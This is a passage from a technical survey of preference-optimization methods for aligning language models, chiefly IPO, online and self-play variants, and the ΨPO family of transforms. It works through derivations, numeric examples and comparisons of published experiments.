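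Evidence from training is weaker. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained a pool of competing models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using four different rules for choosing opponents. Final scores ranged from 0.861 to 0.878, compared with 0.857 for a model trained alone. A schedule that gradually moved to harder opponents scored highest, but the default rule ran for eight iterations and the other three ran for two, so the scores are not directly comparable. Mathematics is also a poor test of the effect in the three-response example, because its problems have correct answers, so people have less reason to disagree about which response is better. About 41% of the contests were draws.

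### An opponent that adapts

In the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that IPO finds the best response to one fixed opponent, so it offers no guarantee against a stronger one. The alternative is to train the opponent too, with each side trying to win more often against the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Both sides play the same policy there, and without a KL penalty that policy wins at least half the time against any other. For a single prompt, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it is the maximal lottery that Maura-Rivero and colleagues favor. In the three-response example, it puts all its weight on A, the Condorcet winner, however often C appears in the data. This removes the threshold, but it also means that B's wide margin over C has no effect. When majority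 preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium mixes responses. In the earlier cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, it gives x half the time, z 30% and y 20%, so y gets the smallest share despite having the highest win rate against a uniform opponent. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by training a model against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty that keeps some weight on the other responses even when a Condorcet winner exists.

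## Identity preference optimization: from objective to training loss

When the opponent is fixed, the best policy has a formula, so there is no equilibrium to search for. A developer could maximize the win rate minus the KL penalty by reinforcement learning with W(y) as the reward, but estimating W(y) and running the reinforcement learning are both resource-intensive. Azar and colleagues derived the IPO loss, which requires neither.

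### From the optimum to a squared loss

Putting W(y) into the closed form for a fixed reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/τ).

Only π* maximizes the objective, which equals a constant minus τ · KL(π ‖ π*), because that divergence is zero only when π = π*.

As in the derivation of DPO, comparing two responses removes the normalizing constant. Let s(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the amount by which the policy has raised y's log-probability above the reference. For every pair of responses, π* satisfies

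s(y) − s(y') = (W(y) − W(y'))/τ.

In the three-response example with μ and π_ref uniform and τ = 0.1, W(B) − W(A) is 0.033, so B's log-ratio should exceed A's by 0.33. That makes B 1.4 times as likely as A, which matches the probabilities of 56% and 40% found earlier.

The next step turns these equations into a loss by squaring the amount by which a policy violates them:

L(π) = average of [ s(y) − s(y') − (W(y) − W(y'))/τ ]², with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

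L is zero at π*. Azar and colleagues prove that it has no other local or global minimum if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses. L is a quadratic function of the policy's logits (its log-probabilities before normalization). It is flat only along the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

Without this proviso, the loss can have more than one minimizer. Suppose π_ref is uniform over three responses and μ never produces the third. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two but does not constrain the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies minimize it.

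### Replacing win rates with single choices

L still contains W, which nobody observes. Azar and colleagues replace W(y) − W(y') with I, which is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise:

average of [ s(y) − s(y') − I/τ ]².

Averaged over all pairs, the loss that uses I and the loss that uses the difference in W differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. I and the difference in W can still disagree on a single pair. For example, I for A against B averages 0.6, while W(A) − W(B) is −0.033 under a uniform opponent.

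We can see why by expanding both squares. The term [s(y) − s(y')]² appears in both, and terms without s don't affect training. This leaves the product of the gap and its target.

1. With true win rates, the product is [s(y) − s(y')] · [W(y) − W(y')], which multiplies out into four terms. Two of them pair a response's log-ratio with its own win rate. Since y and y' have the same distribution, these average to 2 · avg[W(y)s(y)]. The other two mix y with y'. Since the draws are independent, each averages to avg[s] · avg[W], and the average of W is one half, so together they subtract avg[s]. The total is avg[(2W(y) − 1)s(y)].
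2. With single choices, the product is [s(y) − s(y')] · I. Hold y fixed and average over its opponents, and I becomes W(y), which gives avg[W(y)s(y)]. Hold y' fixed instead, and I becomes the probability that y' loses, 1 − W(y'), which gives avg[(1 − W(y'))s(y')]. Subtracting the second from the first gives avg[(2W(y) − 1)s(y)] again.

The step works because each response meets a representative sample of opponents.

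One simplification remains. Each recorded pair can enter the average twice, once with the winner first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. Adding the two squares and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss:

[ s(y_w) − s(y_l) − 1/(2τ) ]².

Every recorded winner thus has the same target lead over the loser. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the reference policy's odds of the winner over the loser by about 148. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss also penalizes a lead above the target. Conflicting labels push the lead in opposite directions, so if y wins a share p of its comparisons with y', the loss on that pair alone is lowest at a lead of (p − ½)/τ, which is zero when annotators split evenly.

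Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use an equivalent form in their code:

−log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) + τ · [s(y_w) − s(y_l)]².

The first term pushes the winner and loser apart at a constant rate. The second pulls their ratio back toward the reference policy's.

### When the pairs are not independent draws

The derivation assumes that y and y' are independent and that both come from μ. Many datasets violate at least one of these assumptions. A developer might sample several responses and send annotators only the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest, or pair every new response with a fixed baseline.

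The IPO loss still has a minimizer, but it is a different score. Chen and colleagues write the loss as a weighted least-squares problem in which each pair has weight μ(y)μ(y') and each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Replacing μ(y)μ(y') with w(y, y'), the share of the dataset made up of that pair, covers the general case. The minimizer is then the set of log-ratios that makes

Σ w(y, y') · [ s(y) − s(y') − (p(y ≻ y') − ½)/τ ]²

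as small as possible. HodgeRank, a method for ranking items from incomplete comparisons, solves the same kind of problem. It treats the items as points on a graph and the comparisons as links, and picks one score per item so that the differences fit the observed margins.

At the minimum of the loss, a response's score is the average score of the responses it was paired with, plus its average margin against them. Sports ratings adjust for a team's schedule in the same way. When both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, every response is compared with the same mix of responses, so the average score of that mix is the same for all of them and the score of y is W(y)/τ plus a constant. (Pairs of identical responses don't matter, because their gap is zero under every policy.) With any other pairing, the mix can differ from one response to another.

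Suppose that 40% of a dataset's comparisons are between A and B, 60% are between B and C, and none are between A and C. The responses in the dataset are then 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. B has the highest win rate against that mixture, 0.60 to A's 0.58. But the least-squares scores rank A first, because they fit both observed margins exactly, with A 0.1/τ above B and B 0.4/τ above C. This fit implies that A always beats C, when the true figure is 60%. At τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by 2.7, whereas optimizing the win rate would multiply it by 0.8.

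When the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, no scores fit the margins exactly. In units of 1/τ, the margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C, and −0.1 for C over A, while the best-fitting score differences are −0.033, 0.267 and −0.233. Each margin exceeds its fitted difference by 0.133, so the residuals form a cycle, even though the majority preferences (A over B, B over C, and A over C) do not. IPO discards these residuals, but a developer could compute them to measure how poorly one score per response describes the annotators' preferences.

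*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) gives a version of the loss that removes the sampling condition. It draws a third response y'' from μ, compares y and y' with it, and uses the difference between the two outcomes, divided by τ, as the target. The average target is then (W(y) − W(y'))/τ for every pair, however the developer chose y and y'. In the A–B and B–C dataset, this version would recover the win rate against whichever μ supplied the third response. It needs two labels per training example instead of one.

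### When one response always wins

Take two responses, y and y', with μ and π_ref both uniform, and suppose that every annotator prefers y. Counting ties with itself, y has a win rate of 0.75 and y' has 0.25. The IPO optimum gives y probability

exp(0.75/τ) / [exp(0.75/τ) + exp(0.25/τ)] = σ(0.5/τ).

IPO gives y probability 0.512 at τ = 10, 0.622 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO gives y probability 1 at every τ because its loss keeps falling as the gap s(y) − s(y') grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

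Labels in preference datasets are unanimous much more often than people are. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have two responses and one label per prompt, which makes every observed preference 0 or 1. Even with three labels on a pair where 80% of people prefer y, all three favor y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). According to Azar and colleagues, two-step RLHF is less affected by this in practice because regularization stops the reward model from fitting infinite rewards, a protection that DPO lacks because it has no separate reward model.

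The derivation of IPO averages over many opponents for the same prompt, so it also fits poorly with data that has one label per prompt. With a single pair, the loss is minimized when the log-ratio of policy to reference probability is 1/(2τ) higher for whichever response won than for the other. The model can then approximate a win rate only by generalizing across similar prompts and responses.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that, because the target is fixed, the trained policy ranks a pair correctly only if the margin 1/(2τ) outweighs any bias toward the loser in the reference policy. At τ = 1, a reference that gives the winner 20% and the loser 80% moves to 29% and 71%, so the policy still prefers the loser. A reference that already gives the winner 95% moves to 97%, whether or not that change is desirable. Hu, He and Wipf prove a general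 version of this for a class of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if training improves the policy on prompts where π_ref was poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where π_ref already matched human preferences. Their ideal policy reflects those preferences in proportion, which the win-rate objective does not aim for, so the theorem is partly an objection to that objective.

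### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on small invented problems with no prompts, which they call bandits. In the first, the dataset compares each pair of three responses once: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The policy consists of three trainable logits. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

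DPO converged to always answering *a* at every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. The least-squares formula gives the exact IPO solution. With a uniform reference, this policy answers *a*, *b* and *c* 45%, 32% and 23% of the time at τ = 1, and answers *a* 96% of the time at τ = 0.1.

In a second experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero regardless of τ, while IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls. The result for DPO follows from its loss, which keeps falling as a response that has only lost becomes less likely. However, the dataset printed in the paper can't have produced these results. In it, a beats b once, b beats a once, and c is never compared, so neither loss affects c's logit. The description would fit a dataset in which c appears and loses. For example, if we add one comparison in which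 c loses to a, IPO at τ = 1 lowers c's probability from 33% to 23%, and DPO drives it to zero.

The last experiment uses four responses and specifies a preference probability for every pair, with a cycle among the first three. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but wins only 25% of the time against the third and fourth. At τ = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response and DPO favored the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99% result. That explanation doesn't hold if pairs were sampled uniformly. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first, so DPO should also rank the fourth first. Uneven sampling or unfinished training could explain the discrepancy.

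The first experiment is the most convincing of the three. It shows that DPO's penalty can have no effect when the preference data are unanimous, a result the mathematics independently supports. But the experiment trains three logits to convergence, so it doesn't show how much this matters for a language model that sees each pair once or twice and stops training early.

### A lower loss can come with a lower win rate

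The argument so far concerns the minimum of the loss, but real training stops short of it. Zhang and Ranganath show that a policy's win rate can fall during training even as its DPO loss decreases, and they extend the argument to IPO and other losses computed directly from recorded pairs.

One cause is that recorded pairs may not cover what the policy now produces. Suppose the opponent produces A and B half the time each, the reference produces C only 1% of the time, and τ = 0.25. All the recorded comparisons are between A and B, and the ideal gap between them is 0.4. A policy that produces A 3% of the time, B 2% and C 95% has a gap of 0.405, so its loss is almost at the minimum, but its win rate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.26. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that the IPO loss controls the ratio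 between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference.

Fresh data from the current policy doesn't fully solve this. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which the DPO loss uses exact preference probabilities and responses drawn from the policy being scored. One policy gives the best, middle and worst responses 60%, 7% and 33% of the time, and another gives them 56%, 43% and 1%. The first has the lower loss (0.59 versus 0.64) but is slightly worse on both parts of the objective that DPO is supposed to optimize, with a lower win rate (0.69 versus 0.70) and a larger divergence from the reference (0.87 versus 0.86).

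The same thing can happen with IPO even when its sampling condition holds exactly. Return to the three-response example with μ and π_ref uniform and τ = 0.1, where the optimum gives C 3.9%, and compare two policies that get only C wrong:

| Policy's mix of A, B and C | IPO loss above its minimum | Win rate | Win rate minus KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41.5%, 57.9%, 0.5% | 1.78 | 0.585 | 0.546 |
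| 35.3%, 49.3%, 15.4% | 1.00 | 0.547 | 0.538 |

The second policy has the lower loss but does worse on the objective the loss was derived from. The loss measures errors on a logarithmic scale and weights C by how often the opponent answers C. Cutting C to a seventh of its ideal probability therefore adds more to the loss than quadrupling that probability, although the cut affects about 3% of the policy's answers and the increase affects about 11%.

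Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by measured win rate instead of loss. Optimizing the win rate directly would avoid the mismatch between the two, but developers might hesitate because the optimizer may not reliably improve it. In their own experiments, Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the win rate itself, with a judge model as the true source of preferences. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the win rate over the starting model was 67% at τ = 0.01 but only 52% at τ = 0.001, even though the optimal policy's win rate cannot fall as the penalty weakens.

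### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO changes where the pairs come from by having the current policy generate both responses. A trained preference model estimates the probability that each response wins, and the IPO loss updates the policy. Training then repeats with new pairs. Each update treats the sampled pairs as fixed data, so it doesn't account for its own effect on future samples.

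Since the policy is now its own opponent, the log-ratio equations hold only when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ),

where p(y ≻ π) is y's win rate against the policy itself. A policy that satisfies this is the best response to itself, which makes it the Nash equilibrium of the game with KL penalties. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average online IPO update has the same direction as self-play in that game. A method designed for one fixed opponent thus becomes a way to train against an adapting one, with no change to the formula for the loss.

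In the three-response example, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the online equilibrium policy gives A 63% of the time, B 30% and C 7%. Ordinary IPO against a uniform opponent gives A 40% of the time, B 56% and C 4%. A leads in the online case because the opponent rarely gives C. C's share is slightly higher than under ordinary IPO because the online opponent gives B, the response that beats C most heavily, less often than a uniform opponent does.

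IPO-MD draws pairs from a mixture of the current and reference policies. A parameter sets the mixture anywhere from self-play to a fixed opponent, π_ref.

An equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it, and training can oscillate instead. The oscillation that Chen and colleagues proved possible arises in a simpler procedure, which solves IPO completely in each round against the previous round's policy. In the symmetric cycle with two-thirds majorities and a fixed uniform reference, this procedure oscillates whenever τ is below about 0.096, unless the policy starts exactly at the equilibrium. They also simulated repeated IPO on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. On the tables with cycles, the policy oscillated more on average when updates were more aggressive or the reference followed the current policy more closely. Only 118 tables had cycles, while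 4,924 met the strong transitivity condition. The cycles are also partly a result of how the tables were built, because each pair was judged on a different, randomly chosen quality.

### IPO beside other methods

Calandriello and colleagues compared online methods on summarization. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy with labels from a 3-billion-parameter preference model and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the summaries. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO, 62% with Nash-MD-PG (an earlier equilibrium method) and 79% with reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, within the variation between random seeds. They also varied τ. IPO and DPO behaved similarly when the penalty was weak, but IPO's score fell much faster as the penalty grew, as one would expect if DPO's penalty has less effect.

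By 2025, researchers were also using IPO as a component of other algorithms. Zhou and colleagues' EGPO takes a trial IPO step against the current policy, then returns to the current policy and takes the real step against the policy the trial produced. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on safety prompts and measured wins with the same preference model that supplied the labels. The best EGPO version won 77% of comparisons with the reference policy, while two online IPO variants won 73% and 67%. EGPO also won about 57% of direct comparisons with the stronger variant. Each EGPO update requires two steps, and Zhou and colleagues chose the reported versions by their win rates against the reference.

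Their results also show that magnetic preference optimization (MPO), another equilibrium method, had a slightly lower win rate against the reference policy than Nash-MD (72% versus 73%) but won about 53% of direct contests between the two. A developer who compared them only by win rate against the reference would have picked Nash-MD, which loses head to head, though the gap between those win rates is small.

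*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses the IPO-MD loss for safety training set up as a game. The stated reason is that preference probabilities are bounded, whereas DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL penalty. The same advantage applies when one of two responses always wins. Bounding the preferences limits how much the policy can gain from any one comparison, but it doesn't make up for comparisons missing from the dataset.

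## Transforming the preference probability: the ΨPO family

IPO averages preference probabilities exactly as they are. A developer could rescale them first, so that a rise from 90% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 59%, or for nothing at all. Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives, ΨPO, that covers all these choices. The policy maximizes

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

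with y drawn from the policy and y' from μ. Ψ (the Greek letter psi) can be any function that never decreases as the probability rises. IPO is the member of the family with Ψ(p) = p.

Each response now has a score g(y), the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over opponents drawn from μ, and g takes the place of W in the closed form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

Adding a constant to Ψ does not change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Multiplying Ψ by a constant has the same effect as dividing τ by it, so the same τ can impose a much stronger penalty under one Ψ than under another. Apart from this scaling, only the shape of Ψ matters.

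### The logit gives back ordinary reward learning

The logit, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), converts a probability into log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, ΨPO with the logit has the same optimal policy as RLHF. The proof is short:

1. Under Bradley–Terry, p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')).
2. The odds p/(1 − p) are then exp(r(y) − r(y')), so Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y').
3. Averaging over y' gives g(y) = r(y) − (average reward of μ's responses).
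4. The second term is the same for every y, so it cancels, leaving π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

The opponent distribution drops out along with that term. The logit works here because it is the inverse of the logistic function. *MallowsPO* (2024) describes Ψ more generally as the inverse of the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. A different link therefore needs a different Ψ. The Mallows model treats each person's ranking as a noisy copy of a central one. Its link varies with the prompt because people agree more on some prompts than on others, so *MallowsPO* lets Ψ depend on the prompt.

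When Bradley–Terry fails, step 2 fails too. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-step RLHF still share an optimal policy, as long as some finite set of rewards minimizes the logistic loss, but that policy generally differs from the optimum of ΨPO with the logit. In the three-response example with uniformly sampled pairs, B's average log-odds are 0.33 higher than A's, but B's reward is only 0.15 higher than A's when the rewards minimize the logistic loss. At τ = 0.1, the first gap multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 26 and the second by about 4. RLHF is therefore "ΨPO with a logit" only to the extent that Bradley–Terry fits the annotators' preferences.

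### What each transform stretches

Two other choices of Ψ are useful for comparison. One is the plain logarithm, Ψ(p) = log p. The other is a step function that equals 1 when p is above one half, ½ when p is one half, and 0 when p is below it. The table shows how much each Ψ rises when p rises by nine percentage points from three starting values.

| Ψ | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
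| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Logit | 2.40 | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| Log | 2.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Step | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The logit magnifies differences in preference probability near 0 and 1, so it rewards responses that win some comparisons by a wide margin and penalizes those that lose some badly. The log magnifies differences only near 0, so it mainly rewards avoiding heavy defeats. The step function depends only on whether the probability is above one half.

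### The same annotators, different winners

With a uniform opponent and self-comparisons counted as ties, the four transforms don't agree on the best of the three responses:

| Ψ | A | B | C | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.333 | B |
| Logit | 0.270 | 0.597 | −0.868 | B |
| Log | −0.572 | −0.572 | −1.304 | A and B tie |
| Step | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 | A |

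A's preference probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and B's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. B has the higher average, and the logit widens its lead because it gives a 0.9 win more than five times the value of a 0.6 win. Under the log, A and B tie. An average of logs is the log of a geometric mean, so the log ranks them by the product of their probabilities, and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 both equal 0.18. The step function counts every win equally, so A leads with two wins to B's one.

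The scores are on different scales, so comparing the resulting policies requires adjusting τ. Setting τ to 0.1 for the identity, 0.2 for the log and 0.4 for the logit makes the slope at p = ½, divided by τ, the same for all three. With a uniform reference policy, the identity then produces A 40% of the time, B 56% and C 4%, while the logit produces A 30% of the time, B 68% and C 2%. The log produces A and B about equally often and rarely produces C. The step function has no comparable slope, but at τ = 0.1 it produces A 96% of the time.

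Ψ also changes how sensitive the result is to the opponent. With the identity, the target switches from A to B when C makes up a quarter of the opponent's responses. With the logit, this happens at about 18%. With the log, it happens at one third if the opponent gives A and B equally often. With the step function, A stays ahead unless C makes up all of the opponent's responses, in which case A and B tie.

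If Bradley–Terry held, none of this could happen, because no Ψ could rank a response above one with a higher reward. When no set of rewards reproduces the preferences, choosing Ψ amounts to choosing a voting rule.

### The step function and the Copeland rule

Averaging the step function over an opponent drawn uniformly at random gives the Copeland rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) defines a candidate's Copeland score as the number of others it beats head to head, and notes that the rule needs only the direction of each majority. A common variant adds half a point for each tie. A Condorcet winner among m candidates scores m − 1, and every other candidate scores less because it loses to the winner (*Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, 2017).

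The result also holds for unequal weights. Against any opponent distribution μ, a Condorcet winner x scores 1 − μ(x)/2, because it ties with itself and gets full credit against everything else. Any other response y loses to x and ties with itself, so it scores at most 1 − μ(x) − μ(y)/2. The Condorcet winner therefore leads by at least (μ(x) + μ(y))/2, so it never scores below another response under the step function, though it can under IPO.

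The drawback of the step function is that it ignores the margin of each win. In Jamieson and colleagues' ten-arm example, it picks the arm that wins every contest with a probability of just 51%. It is also sensitive to estimation error near one half, where an estimate of 0.51 instead of 0.49 changes a loss into a full win.

*Differential Voting* (2026) offers a smoother alternative for training, the "soft Copeland" loss. It passes the difference between two responses' fitted scores through an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so widening an already large lead barely reduces the loss. A penalty on large differences keeps the solution finite. For a single pair, the best difference favors the response that the majority prefers. As the curve gets steeper, the sum of a response's curve values across its comparisons approaches its Copeland count of wins minus losses.

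### Single labels lead back to the win rate

Ψ applies to a probability, but a dataset contains individual choices. Suppose a developer applies Ψ directly to each recorded choice, using Ψ(1) for a win and Ψ(0) for a loss. The average over annotators is

p · Ψ(1) + (1 − p) · Ψ(0) = Ψ(0) + p · [Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)],

which is a straight line in p. Whatever shape a bounded Ψ has between 0 and 1, single labels turn it back into the identity with a rescaled penalty. The logit and the log fare worse because they give infinite values. Any other member of the family needs an estimate of p itself, usually from a trained preference model. The identity is the exception, which is why Azar and colleagues could derive the IPO loss directly from recorded pairs.

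The way a developer records disagreement can therefore change Ψ by accident. Suppose three annotators judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority verdict. A preference probability of 0.6 then becomes 0.648, and 0.9 becomes 0.972. Training on win rate with those labels still targets B, by 0.608 to 0.599. With five annotators per pair, A wins by 0.622 to 0.603. Adding more annotators per pair moves the objective closer to the step function. In a population that really disagrees, using majority voting to remove noise can also change which response the model learns to give.

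### The argument against unbounded transforms

Azar and colleagues object to the logit because it has no upper limit, so it rewards small improvements near certainty as much as large ones elsewhere. For example, a rise in preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the score as a rise from 50% to 91%. When the preference is certain, the KL penalty has no effect, as happens with DPO on unanimous labels.

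The penalty weakens well before that point. Take two responses with uniform μ and π_ref, and suppose a developer wants the trained policy to give the less popular one at least 10% of the time. Under the logit, this requires τ = 2.1 if 99% of annotators prefer the other response, 3.1 if 99.9% do, and 4.2 if 99.99% do, so no single τ is enough for every case. Under the identity, τ = 0.23 is always enough because the two win rates can differ by at most one half. More generally, if the highest and lowest values of Ψ differ by R, training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(R/τ).

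An unbounded Ψ also lets one lopsided comparison outweigh several others. In Azar and colleagues' four-response experiment, the first response beats the second 99% of the time. Under the logit, its average log-odds are 0.60, below the fourth response's 0.82, but raising the 99% to 99.7% would put it first. Under the identity, even 100% would leave it well behind.

RLHF works even though it corresponds to the same unbounded logit. Azar and colleagues attribute this to regularization, which keeps the reward model from fitting infinite rewards. If the model's reward gaps never exceed 5, for example, it treats any preference above 99.3% as 99.3%, so the effective Ψ is a logit capped at ±5. The explanation is plausible, but they support it with observations about earlier training practice and don't measure the effect. It also implies that the protection would depend on how the reward model is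 trained.

Boundedness alone doesn't justify choosing the identity, because a clipped logit and the step function are also bounded, and either would keep the penalty effective. The identity's more distinctive advantage is that developers can train on it with single labels.

### A case for the log

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to justify the log, which is bounded above but not below. The paper calls a response "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen comparison response, and it aims for a model that samples from the starting model's responses, conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should be proportional to π_ref(y) · p(good), with p(good) raised to the power 1/τ to adjust the strength. Matching this to the closed form gives the score log p(good), which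 is ΨPO with the log and an opponent that always gives the comparison response. Under Bradley–Terry, the score is log σ(r(y) − r(comparison)), so a developer can compute it from an ordinary reward model.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the comparison 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At τ = 1, the logit raises the odds of the second relative to the first by a factor of 10, while the log and the identity each raise them by a factor of about 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so the logit would be amplifying noise. At low win rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, the log gives a factor of 10, while the identity still gives about 1.01.

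The log also changes how two objectives combine. Suppose one response beats the comparison 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second beats it 45% of the time on one objective and 99% on the other. Adding log-odds gives the two responses the same score. Adding log probabilities favors the first, because the sum is the log of the probability that a response is good on both counts, assuming the two judgments are independent for a given response. That probability is 1.8 times as high for the first response.

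Wang and colleagues compared the log with the raw reward using PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured responses against a stock refusal for harmlessness, and against the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses for helpfulness. They report that the log gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence from the starting model for each property alone, and substantial improvements at every level of divergence when training on both. With the raw rewards, performance on the combined task fell once the policy had moved far enough from the starting model, a typical sign that a model is exploiting errors in its reward.

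The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the log, because the comparison response also matters. The transformed reward is roughly linear below the comparison response's reward and nearly flat above it. A weak comparison response would shrink the differences between most good responses, so the method depends on combining the log with a strong one.

### When the opponent adapts

The choice of Ψ matters less if the opponent is also trained to win. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, apply Ψ to the game described earlier, without a KL penalty. Assuming no two responses tie, they prove that the equilibrium policy always outputs the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(½) for every probability p above ½ and Ψ(p) < Ψ(½) for every p below ½.

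All four transforms qualify, so they all select A in the three-response example. A never scores below Ψ(½), while any other response scores below Ψ(½) whenever the opponent answers A. Shi and colleagues point out that a learned preference model is a distorted version of the true probabilities. By their theorem, those distortions don't affect the outcome if the model predicts the direction of every majority correctly and treats a response against itself as a tie, but this guarantee doesn't hold against a fixed opponent.

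The transforms also differ when there is no Condorcet winner. A natural requirement is that the policy stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. Shi and colleagues show that, for a continuous Ψ, this requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) to be the same for every t, in addition to the second condition above. The identity and the logit satisfy this, but the log doesn't.

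A constructed example shows that the log can fail badly. Three responses form a cycle in which each wins 99% of the time against the next. A fourth response wins 49% of the time against each of the three. Under the log, the fourth scores −0.71 against each of the others. Each member of the cycle averages −1.77 against an even mix of the three, because it wins only 1% of the time against one of them. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives the fourth response, although a majority prefers each of the other three to it.

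### Comparing the transforms on Pythia-2.8b

The Pythia-2.8b runs mentioned earlier are part of a larger comparison Zhang and Ranganath ran to test whether these differences appear in trained language models. They first fine-tuned the model on responses from two datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness (HH), and used the result as both the opponent and the reference policy. A second Pythia model, the judge, was used to relabel the training pairs and to compute the final win rates on 100 test prompts.

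They varied three things:

- the transform (identity, logit or log);
- the penalty strength (τ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1);
- the source of preference probabilities during training (the judge itself, a second judge trained on its labels, or a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on them).

Across the two datasets this makes 72 combinations, all trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging the published win rates over penalties and sources gives:

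| Dataset | Identity | Logit | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH: mean win rate (range) | 62% (43–70) | 57% (42–70) | 46% (34–67) |
| OpenAssistant: mean win rate (range) | 57% (50–67) | 56% (44–67) | 60% (55–63) |

The log did worst on HH and best on OpenAssistant. With the Bradley–Terry reward model and τ = 0.001, for example, the logit, identity and log won 70.5%, 65.7% and 35.4% of comparisons on HH, but 62.1%, 62.0% and 63.1% on OpenAssistant. Of the 24 combinations of dataset, source and penalty, the identity came first in ten, the logit in nine and the log in five. The identity's lead on HH is somewhat uncertain because three of its results there, including their error estimates, are identical to two decimal places. That would be surprising for three separately trained models and might be a copying error.

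Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimization matters more than any of these design choices. Training loss was clearly correlated with win rate (p = 0.00008), while the source of preferences (p = 0.97) and the penalty strength (p = 0.13) were not. Pairwise comparisons of the transforms gave p-values of 0.54, 0.87 and 0.87. However, those tests pool all the settings, so a transform that does badly on one dataset and well on the other can appear to make no difference. The results show that no transform is reliably best, but they don't show that the choice has no effect.

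Other results are more direct evidence that optimization was a problem. In 19 of the 72 combinations, the trained model won less than half its comparisons with the model it started from. Two of those runs used the identity, for which the optimal policy can't do worse than 50% against its starting point. A side experiment on the logit provides even clearer evidence. Step 3 of the equivalence proof subtracts the opponent's average reward, a constant that doesn't affect the optimum. Skipping this subtraction raised the win rate on HH at τ = 0.001 from 51.8% to 70.5%, apparently because it made the gradient estimates less noisy. The main comparison skipped the subtraction for the logit with the reward model but not for the other transforms, which gave that version of the logit an advantage unrelated to its shape.

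The judge's preferences were also artificial, because Zhang and Ranganath multiplied its log-odds by five to simulate more opinionated annotators. This turns a 60% preference into 88%. Applying the identity to the sharpened probabilities is equivalent to applying an S-shaped Ψ, partway between the identity and a step function, to the original ones. For the logit, the sharpening only makes the penalty five times weaker. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the transforms would compare on annotators who are split 60 to 40, where the transforms lead to different best responses in the three-response example.

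## How far the policy moves: regularization, best-of-n and collapse to one response

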